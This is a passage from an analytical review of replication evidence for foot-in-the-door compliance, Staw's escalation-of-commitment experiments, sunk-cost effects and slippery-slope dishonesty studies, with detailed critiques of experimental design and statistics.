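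The same article reports a direct replication of the 1966 experiment in Poland and Ukraine, run in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. This is discouraging, but non-significant results are hard to interpret when the likely effect is small. A study needs about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 22% to 29%.

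No preregistered replication of Freedman and Fraser appears to have been published by late 2026. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, which lists attempts to repeat published findings, has no entry for their study on its page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The page also omits the Polish and Ukrainian replication, so a missing entry does not prove that nobody has tried. It does record one successful replication of the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which people become more willing to grant a request after refusing a larger one. That result does not support the claim that small steps upwards raise compliance, because the requests get smaller.

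Even a large and reliable foot-in-the-door effect would be hard to generalize to Milgram's experiments. The householder in a foot-in-the-door study decides whether to give up some time, and refusing leads at worst to an awkward end to a phone call. Milgram's teacher decides whether to hurt a man who is protesting in the next room, while a scientist sits nearby and tells him to continue. The teacher also has only seconds between requests, while the householder has days.

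The usual explanation, that people infer what they are like from acts they chose freely, also fits Milgram's situation poorly. A teacher who gives a shock because the experimenter told him to can attribute it to the instructions, so he has little reason to conclude that he is the sort of person who gives shocks. Grzyb and Doliński cite experiments from 1976 and 1981 in which a chain of several small requests raised compliance. These experiments answer the objection that the ordinary effect involves only two requests, but they did not include an order to do harm.

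### The same final request, with and without the steps

To measure the effect of gradual steps, an experimenter has to make the same final request of every participant and vary only what comes before it. This requires at least two groups, but a third makes the result much easier to interpret.

| Group | Before the final request | Final request |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Nine shocks, rising from 15 to 135 volts | 150 volts |
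| Flat | Nine shocks of 15 volts | 150 volts |
| Immediate | Nothing | 150 volts |

The difference in compliance between the gradual and immediate groups is the total effect of working up to the high shock, which includes practice, time spent with the experimenter and having already shocked the learner several times. The flat group shares all of these, so any higher compliance in the gradual group than in the flat one must come from the rising sequence. The observers who saw a sudden jump in Gino and Bazerman's experiment served much the same purpose. The learner's reactions also need to be controlled. If he cries out only as the voltage rises, the gradual group hears more suffering than the others, and the comparison has the same weakness as the one-shock test.

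The experimenter must also count everybody who started. Steps give people extra chances to leave, and those who leave early never hear the final request. Suppose 1% of the gradual group refuses at each of the nine earlier switches and 5% of the rest refuse at the tenth. The share who give the final shock is:

0.99⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 0.87

If 87% of the immediate group also agrees, the steps have not changed how many people give 150 volts. An experimenter who looked only at those who reached the tenth switch would compare 95% with 87% and wrongly conclude that the steps had an effect. The gap would exist because the people most likely to refuse had already quit.

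## How well escalation of commitment replicates

Unlike Milgram's, Staw's original experiment included the comparison his claim depends on. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) varied who had made the first choice of division and whether that division then recovered or went on losing money. Staw compared how much each of the four resulting groups, of about 60 people each, gave to that division from a second budget of $20 million.

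### Why the finding is an interaction

Participants who had made the first choice themselves gave their division an average of 64.8% of the new budget (about $13 million) if it had gone on losing money, and 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it had recovered. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) quote these averages in *Escalation Bias* and add that the tendency to favour a failing division was weaker among participants who had inherited the first choice.

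The gap of 18.8 percentage points alone does not show that people were defending their own decision. Responsible participants sent most of the money to the weaker division whether they had chosen it (64.8%) or the other one (54.0%). They may reasonably have thought that a division in trouble needs money more than one that has recovered. Staw's inheriting groups help show how much of the gap this opinion can explain, because they saw the same figures but had no decision of their own to defend.

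Statisticians call the result that Staw needed an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (own choice, bad result − own choice, good result) − (inherited choice, bad result − inherited choice, good result)

The invented averages below, for the share of money that goes to the division chosen first, show why neither difference is enough alone.

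| What moves people | Own choice, bad result | Own choice, good result | Inherited, bad result | Inherited, good result | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for whatever they chose | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Concern for the weaker division | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| A need to rescue their own failing choice | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15 points |

If every participant received bad news, researchers would find the first row's difference between those who made the first choice and those who inherited it, and might mistake that difference for escalation. They might make the same mistake with the second row if every participant had made the first choice. Only the last row fits Staw's claim, and researchers need all four groups to recognise it.

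### Meta-analyses and the sunk-cost effect

In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published *Cleaning up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of factors that might make escalation more or less likely, including responsibility for the first decision. Such a meta-analysis can compare how strongly different factors are associated with escalation, but it is a less direct check on Staw's interaction, because a study that gave all its participants bad news can contribute to the average for responsibility without showing that the failure made any difference.

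Researchers often discuss escalation together with the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to give weight to money, time or effort that one cannot get back. Sunk costs can influence two kinds of decision. The first is whether to use something already bought. Somebody who has a theatre ticket but would now prefer to have dinner with a friend may go to the play because he has paid for it. The second is whether to put more money into something unfinished, as the backers of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had to decide when it was already far over budget. Escalation of commitment concerns the second kind, and money already spent is only one possible reason for continuing. Barkett and colleagues list others, including a sense that the project is nearly finished.

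The evidence for sunk-cost effects is fairly good. Across 98 measured effects from research published between 1976 and 2013, past spending influenced people's decisions on average, especially among students and the young. In one well-known scenario by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people imagined they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend. Many chose the more expensive trip although they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered report, replicated two of three later studies by Arkes on people's dislike of waste.

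Results from decisions with real consequences are less consistent. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier showed no sign of using it more. In a computerised treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to keep digging there. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect in a behavioural task. By contrast, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports greater persistence in two preregistered experiments. In the first, participants were more likely to continue after investing effort themselves, even when stopping would have wasted nothing. In the second, participants persisted more after a partner had invested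 effort.

The sunk-cost literature doesn't directly support Staw's claim about responsibility, though some people cite it for that purpose, because it is evidence for a different effect. In Staw's experiment, the company had spent the same $10 million whoever had picked the division. A general reluctance to waste money should therefore have affected participants who made the choice and those who inherited it equally, producing no interaction.

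### Replications of Staw's task

Ming Singer and Alan Singer reported an early failure to replicate Staw's result in 1985. They ran only the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, where participants were responsible for the earlier decision and received bad news about it. Their 96 participants gave the failing division an average of 46% of the funds, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. But the Singers had no comparison group, and people in their sample might have given a recovered division even less.

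Armstrong and colleagues used case materials from Staw's study, which he had sent them, but changed the spending from research and development to advertising or product design. They put all participants in the responsible role and varied only whether the chosen division did well. Some participants read that the follow-up figures covered five years, and others read five quarters. The seven comparisons involved 365 students.

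| Decision | Period of the figures | Participants | Share to own choice after bad results | Share to own choice after good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising | Years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising | Years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising | Quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising | Quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design | Years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
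| Product design | Quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven comparisons, participants gave their division less after bad results than after good ones. Averaged across all seven and weighted by sample size, they gave about 1.7 percentage points less after bad results. The tests published for two of the experiments imply that individual allocations had a standard deviation of 20 to 26 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points less for a failing division to about 3 points more, far below Staw's gap of 18.8 points. This is strong evidence that responsible people do not generally favour a failing choice. The experiments do not test the interaction between responsibility and results, because no participant inherited someone else's decision.

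Białek and colleagues did include all four groups. Their participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones (p = 0.018), and making the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (p = 0.83). Białek and colleagues describe the preference for success as consistent with Staw, but this seems to be a mistake, because Staw's participants who had made the first choice gave more to a division that had failed.

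The interaction they tested was also not significant (p = 0.70), but the test was less sensitive than the sample size suggests. They calculated an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26, which applies to a comparison between two halves of the sample. An interaction compares four groups of about 90, each subject to chance variation, so it would have to be about 0.59 standard deviations to have the same chance of detection. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval that extends to roughly half a standard deviation, or about 12 percentage points if allocations varied as much as in the marketing experiments. Responsibility could therefore still have a moderate effect. However, the data almost rule out the possibility that responsible participants gave more to failing divisions than to successful ones.

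Economists have obtained a more favourable result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment with the standard methods of experimental economics, which usually include paying participants according to their decisions. They varied whether participants were responsible for an earlier investment, whether they then received a good or bad signal about it, and whether the signal came with a financial gain or loss. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a loss. This suggests that responsibility can matter under particular conditions, but it supports a narrower claim than Staw's because those conditions include a financial loss.

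*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) examined the usual practical advice drawn from Staw, that an organisation should hand a failing project to somebody new. The FLoRA Replication Atlas records the replication as mixed because the first of its two experiments found no evidence that the difference between old and new decision makers lasts over time. If that difference fades after the first follow-up decision, replacing the manager of a long project will not help for long.

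*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a preregistered replication in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports partial support for Staw. That is not enough to confirm his main finding, because a replication of a two-factor design can reproduce the effect of one factor without reproducing the interaction. The other two replications in the article failed. One was also a test of responsibility, based on a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong, which had reported that people invest more in a failing project when they are responsible for it and when they expect to regret withdrawing. The other repeated a 1996 study on how feedback changes people's willingness to take risks.

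The clearest replication failures are for the claim that people who made a choice will usually put more money into it when it goes badly. Responsibility may still have a smaller effect, or an effect only under certain conditions.

### How a large literature can coexist with weak replications

Selective publication could produce this pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose responsibility has a real but small effect of d = 0.15. With 60 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant at the usual threshold only if the observed effect is at least about 0.36. Every significant result in the expected direction would then be at least 2.4 times the true effect. If journals published mainly these results, the average published effect could stay far too high even after decades of new studies.

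Two other findings about escalation have also failed to replicate. In a widely cited 1987 study, Conlon and Parks reported that people responsible for a failure look for different information from people who are not. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) repeated the study with a much larger sample and found no such bias, nor did they find it in two further experiments with improved methods. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 paper by Itamar Simonson and Staw, compared ways of reducing escalation, including holding people accountable for how they decide. In 2021, a team led by Stefan Schulz-Hardt followed the original procedure as closely as possible and did not reproduce the effects of accountability. These failures are what we would expect if the first studies had overestimated the effects, though they do not measure publication bias.

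Changes to the materials might also explain the different results, since no replication used exactly the conditions of the original. Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because, they argued, explaining a choice also helps people remember the case, which makes the two effects hard to separate. This omission might explain their result, but not those of the marketing experiments, in which participants did explain their choices. The marketing experiments' results might instead be due to asking about advertising rather than product development. Research takes longer to pay off than an advertising campaign, so a few bad years are a weaker reason to abandon it. But Białek and colleagues kept the decision about product development and still found no escalation.

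No single change explains both failed replications. Staw's effect may require both a written justification and a long-term investment. If so, researchers should be careful about extending it to decisions that resemble his even less than those in the replications did.

The samples also differed. Staw tested undergraduates who volunteered for course credit, and had them put their names on their answers. Białek and colleagues recruited people online and by word of mouth, and included no attention checks. Completion times before exclusions ranged from 35 seconds to about two days. Careless answers would make any effect harder to find. But the participants who remained after exclusions responded to the divisions' results, and only 11% split the money equally, which was the easiest way to finish without thinking.

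Being observed may matter more to escalation than paying attention. In one experiment in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. An anonymous survey removes most of the pressure of being observed. But anonymity cannot be the whole explanation, because Armstrong and colleagues collected names or identification numbers in at least two of their experiments and found no escalation there either.

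Even successful replications are hard to interpret, because the groups differ in which division they prefer. Nearly all responsible participants prefer the division they chose, while many of the people who inherit that choice would have chosen the other division. Suppose everyone gives 60% of the money to the division they prefer. Responsible participants will then give an average of 60% to the division they chose. If half of the inheritors would have made the same choice, they will give that division an average of 50%. The experiment will show a 10-point effect of responsibility, even though responsibility didn't change anyone's allocation.

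Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey tested this in two experiments in *Preference-based escalation* (2009). Participants who had inherited a choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had made it. Responsibility had no effect beyond its link with preference. If this is right, the original effect may be real but not caused by a need for self-justification, the usual explanation. The effect would also vary between studies depending on how strongly participants preferred one option at the start. The two divisions in Staw's case had very similar records, which gives participants little reason to strongly prefer either.

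### When continuing is reasonable

Extra investment in a failing division is an error only if the money had a better use. In economic theory, a manager should invest wherever the next dollar will bring the highest return, regardless of how earlier investments turned out. Participants in Staw's task could not work out where that was, because they saw only each division's past sales and earnings.

The figures that Armstrong and colleagues took from Staw give little basis for choosing between the two divisions. Over the five years, the better division's annual earnings rose from $0.02 million to $1.28 million, and the worse division's annual losses grew from $1.12 million to $4.16 million. The figures do not show what another $20 million would do for either. The recovering division might need no help, or its recovery might show that money works well there. The failing division might be beyond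 rescue, or it might need one more investment to finish a product. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a rational person could defend investing in either.

In the product-design experiment, 78 of 127 participants (61%) wrote that they would have liked more information. Participants typically explained that they wanted to spread the risk and avoid abrupt changes until they knew more, which is sensible under such uncertainty.

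The quality of the evidence cannot explain the interaction if inheritors see the same table and invest less in the failing division. But the interaction shows only that the two groups decided differently, and the inheritors may have given up too early. To show that escalation is a mistake, an experiment has to give participants enough information to identify the better investment. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that escalation might disappear if participants had that information.

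### Action and inaction

Small changes in how an experimenter describes the options can also alter the result. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, began with the idea that bad results make people feel they ought to do something. In an earlier study about football coaches whose teams had lost, 78% of participants expected a coach who had changed his team to feel more regret than one who hadn't. The figure was 31% when participants read that both teams had also lost the previous match.

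Feldman and Wong asked participants to imagine having personally started a $10 million project to hide planes from radar. Half the money was gone, and a competitor had just launched a better product. In one version, the project would close unless the participant authorised more funds; in the other, it would continue unless the participant stopped it. Participants then rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

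| Experiment | Participants | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hong Kong students | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | American adults online | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | American adults online | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Hong Kong students | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

People were more willing to continue when continuing was the active option. The combined effect across the experiments, with 776 participants, was d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The effect was not significant in the second experiment alone. In the fourth, participants gave these ratings after imagining how each decision might turn out. Before they did so, the difference was 0.27.

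The two versions differed in more than the words "take action". When stopping required action, participants read that the whole budget had already been approved, and in the first experiment they also read that stopping would violate a long-term commitment. Both details would probably encourage people to continue. Participants still continued less in this version, so the effect of action itself may be somewhat larger than measured. A more serious limitation is that all four experiments used the same story about radar, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to other decisions.

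Two of the experiments included a third version that, like most escalation research, did not specify which option required action. Participants split almost evenly on whether continuing did, so people in the same experiment may understand the choice differently. Feldman and Wong suggest that Staw's participants may have seen investing in the failing division as taking action, which would have raised their investment.

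That could help explain why the share given to a failing division varies so much between studies. It explains Staw's interaction less convincingly, because his responsible and inheriting participants faced the same final question. They also had to allocate all $20 million, so giving money to either division was an action. Researchers who test persistence in people, or in a language model as Barkett and colleagues did, can use both versions and check whether their conclusion holds in each.

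### Bad investments and broken rules

Most escalation research concerns people who may be spending money badly. Even a perfect replication of Staw's findings would not show whether responsibility for a failing choice makes people more willing to lie, break a rule or harm someone. A manager could easily put his whole legitimate budget into a doomed product and still refuse to falsify a sales report.

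The research also provides limited support for the idea that each step of wrongdoing makes a worse one easier to take. Staw's participants made only one follow-up decision. When he and Frederick Fox asked for several in 1977, investment did not decline steadily, and participants invested more at the third decision than at the second. But Armstrong and colleagues cite later experiments by McCain in 1986 and Garland and Newport in 1991, in which escalation appeared at first but did not persist as the bad news continued. That pattern is close to the opposite of incremental wrongdoing.

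Escalation is closest to misconduct when the decision maker's interests differ from those of the person whose money is at risk. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager may protect his own record by supporting a failing project until it succeeds, even if this hurts the company. Martens and Orzen cite the memoir of Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden and growing losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson kept increasing his bets to win back earlier losses, and he deceived his employer. Staw's task resembles the betting, but participants have no losses to hide and nobody to deceive.

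In 2019 Ethan Meyers, Białek and colleagues reported that sunk costs distort moral judgement, so that people find a harmful act more acceptable when somebody has already invested in it. This finding is more relevant to wrongdoing than studies of research budgets are. However, the participants judged imaginary cases, and people may excuse an imagined act that they would not carry out themselves.

A direct test could keep Staw's four groups and add an opportunity to cheat. After seeing the results, participants would report their division's figures to a board that decides whether to continue funding it. The experimenter would know the true figures. If escalation leads to wrongdoing, people with a failing division should falsify the report more often when they chose the division than when they inherited it, and the difference should be smaller or absent when the division has done well. The groups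 would also need to like their divisions equally at the start, or the experiment would repeat the problem Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in the original.

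## How well slippery-slope dishonesty replicates

Three designs dominate the research on slippery-slope dishonesty. Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) tracked individuals' lies over many trials. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) compared people whose temptation to cheat grew slowly with people who faced it suddenly. Gino and Bazerman (2009) studied people who observed someone else's cheating. Because the designs test different claims, a successful replication of one would not confirm the other two.

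### Lies about a jar of coins

Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot told each participant to advise a partner, who was really an actor, about how much money a jar of pennies held. The participant saw a large picture of the jar for three seconds, and the partner supposedly had a worse view. In the baseline version, both earned more if the partner's estimate was accurate. In the other versions, the participant learned privately that a high estimate would benefit the participant at the partner's expense, the partner at the participant's expense, or both of them.

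Nobody told participants to lie or asked them to confess. The researchers measured each lie by comparing a participant's advice about a jar with their advice about the same jar in the baseline version. In an example from *How the brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, 2017), a participant advises £25 for a jar he would otherwise put at £20, which counts as £5 of dishonesty.

The jars held between £15 and £35, and each version ran for 60 trials. Among 55 participants, lies grew over the trials when lying benefited the participant, whether the partner lost or gained. The average lie was £7.11 when the partner lost and £12.84 when both gained. When lying would have cost the participant money, the average lie was close to zero and did not grow.

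That comparison is weak because lies that people never tell cannot grow. A second experiment, with 25 people, therefore included a version in which a wrong estimate helped the partner and cost the participant nothing. People lied for their partners, but those lies did not grow significantly, while lies for their own benefit grew. Self-serving lies also grew in versions where low estimates paid instead of high ones, so a general drift towards higher guesses cannot explain the result.

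Garrett and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 and 0.83 between trial number and dishonesty, but these figures can make the effect seem larger than it is, because they first averaged the lies of all 55 people on each trial, which removes most of the noise in individual behaviour. Their tests on individuals imply a more moderate tendency. When lying came at the partner's expense, the average upward trend was about 0.46 times the standard deviation of individual trends. If those trends followed a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of participants lied more as they went on.

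Dishonesty growing over time does not prove that early lies caused the later ones. Participants may have started cautiously and become bolder once they were sure that nobody would object. They received no feedback and were paid for one trial picked at random, which limited what they could learn, but completing 40 trials without a complaint is itself reassuring. A better test would have some participants complete 40 baseline trials before the payment rule changed, then compare their first self-serving lies with those that other participants tell after 40 trials of lying. If earlier lies make later ones easier, the participants who have already been lying should tell bigger lies.

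Participants seem to have known how dishonest they were being, even as their lies gradually grew. According to Garrett's slides, when the researchers asked people how dishonest their last answer had been, their estimates showed no significant error.

### What the brain scans can show

Twenty-five of the 55 participants did the task in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The researchers looked at areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. A lie of a given size went with a weaker signal late in the series than early on. They then tested whether a fall in the signal predicted a bigger lie on the next trial, using two quantities:

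fall in signal = (signal ÷ size of lie) on the previous trial − (signal ÷ size of lie) on this trial

growth in lying = size of lie on the next trial − size of lie on this trial

Suppose a participant's signal is 6 units for a £2 lie and 6 units for a £3 lie, so the signal per pound falls from 3 units to 2. Garrett and colleagues expected this participant to increase the next lie by more than someone whose signal had stayed at 3 units per pound. They found this pattern on average for self-serving lies (p = 0.021), but not in the version where lying cost the participant money.

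"The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty" suggests that lying feels bad at first, that the feeling fades with repetition, and that people then lie more because less holds them back. The timing fits this explanation, since the amygdala signal falls before the lie grows, but a change in attitude could produce both. A participant who stops caring about the partner on trial 20 might show a weaker signal immediately and tell a bigger lie on trial 21, even if the weaker signal didn't cause the bigger lie.

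Practice is another possible explanation. After 40 lies, a participant may have settled on a routine, such as adding £10 to whatever the jar seems to hold, and a routine takes less thought and may cause less excitement. The signal did not simply decline over time, which counts against general boredom. But the scanner analysis compared self-serving lies with a version in which people hardly lied, so it cannot show whether their emotions faded or they got better at lying. Scanning people while they told lies that helped only the partner would have been more useful, because those lies are just as repetitive but did not grow significantly.

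The two quantities could also correlate even if the brain had no influence on behaviour, because both include the size of the current lie. To test this, the researchers reran the analysis 1,000 times, pairing one person's brain data with another person's lies. More than 95% of these mismatched runs failed to produce the result. The shared term alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a change of attitude or growing practice still could, since either would link a person's brain signal to that person's own lies.

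A sample of 25 people is small for this kind of claim. The p-value implies an effect of about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, Tom Johnstone, a University of Reading neuroscientist not involved in the study, called the idea intriguing but said researchers needed to replicate the results in a larger sample and examine other brain regions that regulate emotion.

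Showing that emotion restrains lying requires an experiment that changes the emotion. Garrett and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which Schachter and Latané gave students a drug that reduces bodily arousal. Students who took the drug and responded to it were about twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo. Counting only those who responded weakens the comparison, because they may have differed from the placebo group in other ways. Even taken at face value, the experiment suggests only that less arousal leads to more cheating. It does not show that repeated cheating reduces arousal, which the explanation also requires.

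### Gradual and sudden temptation

Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian ran the comparison that Garrett's design lacks. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) links gradual decline to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the team ran four experiments and argued that people find small offences easier to justify than large ones.

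*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes the method and reanalyses some of the data. One experiment used a dots task, in which a box appears briefly on a screen, with dots on both sides of a diagonal line. Participants report which side has more dots, but choosing one of the sides pays more, whether or not the answer is right. When the low-paying side has more dots, participants earn more by answering falsely.

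In this experiment, 92 people each completed 50 rounds. One group got more and more chances to cheat, while the other got none until the last five rounds, when both groups had the same five chances. Reeck and Ariely counted the participants who chose the higher-paying side every time in those last rounds. In the gradual group, 12 of 46 people did so (26.1%), compared with 3 of 46 in the abrupt group (6.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 34 percentage points. They found the same pattern in another of Welsh's experiments, with 207 people.

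This is better evidence for the gradual-step effect than anything from the obedience experiments, because both groups faced the same final temptation. But by then the gradual group had had many more chances to cheat. As in the obedience design, only a third group given a steady supply of chances from the beginning could separate the effect of the gradual increase from the effects of practice or of learning that nobody intervened.

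The timing of the measurements weakens the evidence that moral disengagement caused the cheating. Just before the last five rounds, participants rated excuses, such as the claim that picking the wrong side was acceptable "as long as you tried". People in the gradual group accepted the excuses more readily, and those who accepted them were more likely to cheat continuously. But Reeck and Ariely report that everyone they classified as a continuous cheater had begun an unbroken run of higher-paying answers before rating the excuses. Anyone who was already cheating by then may have accepted the excuses because of the cheating.

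Reeck and Ariely's analysis uses the same participants as Welsh's work, so it isn't an independent replication. It also reuses the data from Garrett's 25 scanned participants, and Ariely was one of Garrett's co-authors. Reeck and Ariely mention no independent replication of either experiment in their discussion of earlier research. Someone may have attempted one, but until such results appear, both findings rest on data from the teams that first reported them.

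### Sliding, switching and staying level

As with the rule violations on Milgram's tapes, a smooth group average may hide abrupt changes in individuals. Reeck and Ariely argue that similar changes are common. In their pilot study, 36 students did 100 rounds of the dots task for money, earning ten times as much for choosing one side as for the other. Nineteen of them (53%) began giving the higher-paying answer every time at some point between the third round and the 89th, and continued until the end.

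They call this a transition to continuous cheating, but their definition does not require a transition. A participant meets it by giving the paying answer in every one of the last tenth of the rounds in which lying paid, and in any other rounds that fell between them. In the pilot, that tenth was about five rounds. Someone who lies at random in 90% of the rounds in which lying pays, from start to finish, has a 59% chance of lying in all of the last five. In a later experiment, at least one participant counted as having made the transition on the first trial.

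Some participants did switch to continuous cheating. In the pilot, those who did so had lied in only 29% of the tempting rounds before their final run, about the same as everybody else (23%). But in the next experiment, with 78 students, the future continuous cheaters had already lied in 47% of tempting rounds, compared with 18% for the others, so the two groups differed well before anyone switched.

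Response times also fell after the switch, from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds in the tempting rounds of the pilot. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that people had stopped making a moral decision each time. But people would also respond faster if they had decided to press the same key in every round, since they would no longer need to compare the two sides.

In the jar task, 52% of Garrett's scanned participants met the same definition when lying hurt the partner and 72% did when it helped both, but only 8% did when lying cost the participant money. These figures do not show whether the lies grew smoothly or suddenly, because a person can lie on every trial and still vary the amount. Garrett's participants also stopped well short of the largest lies they could have told.

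Cheating doesn't always increase with repetition. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues had 89 people play four rounds of the dots task. Before each round, a rigged slot machine either gave participants $2.50 or took away the same amount. The table shows how many ended each round cheating continuously.

| Round | After winning (42 people) | After losing (47 people) |
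|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (19%) | 18 (38%) |
| 2 | 11 (26%) | 25 (53%) |
| 3 | 10 (24%) | 26 (55%) |
| 4 | 11 (26%) | 31 (66%) |

Among the winners, the number hardly changed after the second round. Among the losers it kept rising, but they were also losing more money each time, so a growing sense of unfairness could explain the rise as well as repetition can. The winners had as many opportunities to cheat, and most never cheated regularly. The lies that Garrett's participants told to benefit their partners also stayed steady. Together, these results suggest that repetition alone is not enough to make dishonesty grow.

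Other research predicts different patterns. Reeck and Ariely mention studies of moral compensation, the tendency to make up for a bad act with a good one, but note that these usually cover only two acts in a row. If people compensate over longer periods, their dishonesty should rise and fall instead of climbing. Daniel Effron and colleagues reported in 2015 that people cheat more when they believe they have reached their last opportunity, apparently because they would regret missing it. In an experiment with a known end, this late increase could be mistaken for a slippery slope. Effron's team thought the effect might be limited to series of fewer than 20 opportunities, which would make it less of a concern for Garrett's 60 trials.

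Reeck and Ariely also found a simple way to reduce continuous cheating, which was to show people a running count of how often they had chosen each side. In an experiment with 79 people, 10% of those who saw the count ended up cheating continuously, compared with 45% of those who saw only their earnings. Participants who cheated continuously rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs, so the habit had not changed their idea of what honesty requires.

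### The steep cliff

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption: Slippery Slope or Steep Cliff?* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to the slippery slope. According to Jacobs's article *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, the team ran four experiments and concluded that the popular picture of gradual moral decline is wrong. Participants were more likely to commit serious corruption when they could do so at once than when they had to work up to it.

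Köbis was more cautious in comments to the psychology news site PsyPost, saying that corruption "does not always emerge gradually". He suggested that people may be reluctant to act corruptly again and again, especially when the decisions come in quick succession, and may prefer to get the whole benefit from one act. On this account, small steps add to the moral burden, because someone who takes three small bribes on the way to a large one has committed four corrupt acts instead of one.

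The experiments gave people different choices, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Welsh's. Welsh's abrupt group had no earlier chance to cheat, and the gradual group could pass up the early chances and still face the final ones. If people can take a large bribe only after accepting a small one, those who refuse the small bribe never get the larger offer. Suppose 60% of people accept the small bribe and 70% of those then accept the large one. Then 42% of people accept the large bribe, fewer than if it were offered immediately and 50% accepted. Small steps would then reduce serious corruption overall, even though people who had accepted the small bribe were more likely to accept the large one than people offered it immediately.

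As with the refusals in Milgram's experiments, that greater willingness could come from sorting alone. To show that the first bribe changes people, researchers would have to randomly assign them to commit or not commit the small offence, which is hard to do without ordering them to. People could then attribute the act to the instructions, which was also a problem in Milgram's experiments.

Research on accounting gives the slippery slope little support either. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* examined whether earlier minor indiscretions make executives more willing to misreport earnings. It found that executives were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings targets, whether or not minor indiscretions had come first.

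### Observers of slow decline

In Gino and Bazerman's first experiment, participants approved inflated estimates more often when the estimates had risen gradually than when they had jumped. The participants might have knowingly approved wrong figures for money, or they might have come to believe the figures. Gino and Bazerman ran a second experiment, with 74 people, to try to find out which.

This experiment was the same as the first until round 12. In the two rounds after the estimates reached $14, people who had seen the slow rise approved 43% of the estimates, and people who had seen the jump approved 12%. In the last four rounds, participants instead made their own estimates of jars that held about $10. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others.

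Gino and Bazerman conclude that the slow rise partly changed what participants believed, though not enough to convince them that the jars held $14. If so, some of the approvals were honest mistakes. Auditors who no longer know what normal accounts look like need better reference figures, while those who knowingly approve false accounts for a fee need different incentives.

The payment rule makes it hard to tell these apart. Participants earned 8% of their own estimate whenever it was within 10% of the true amount, so the most profitable answer for a jar holding $10 was $11. Both groups had a reason to guess high, and those who had seen the slow rise may have been more willing to try it. Gino and Bazerman raise a similar possibility and say that two further experiments rule it out.

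The published statistics also contain a mistake. The test comparing 43% with 12% gives a chi-square value of 24.10 for 200 observations, but 74 people judging two estimates each make only 148 judgments. Treating the two percentages as counts out of 100 produces exactly 24.10. The real counts, about 32 and 9 approvals out of 74 in each group, produce about 17.8. The difference is still highly significant, and a mistake like this is no sign of misconduct, but readers should check the printed figures before relying on them.

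More seriously, a direct replication of one representative study from the paper did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this on Many Co-Authors in February 2025, adding that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, a list in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, includes Fong and colleagues' 2025 replication of the first experiment, which is probably the one he means.

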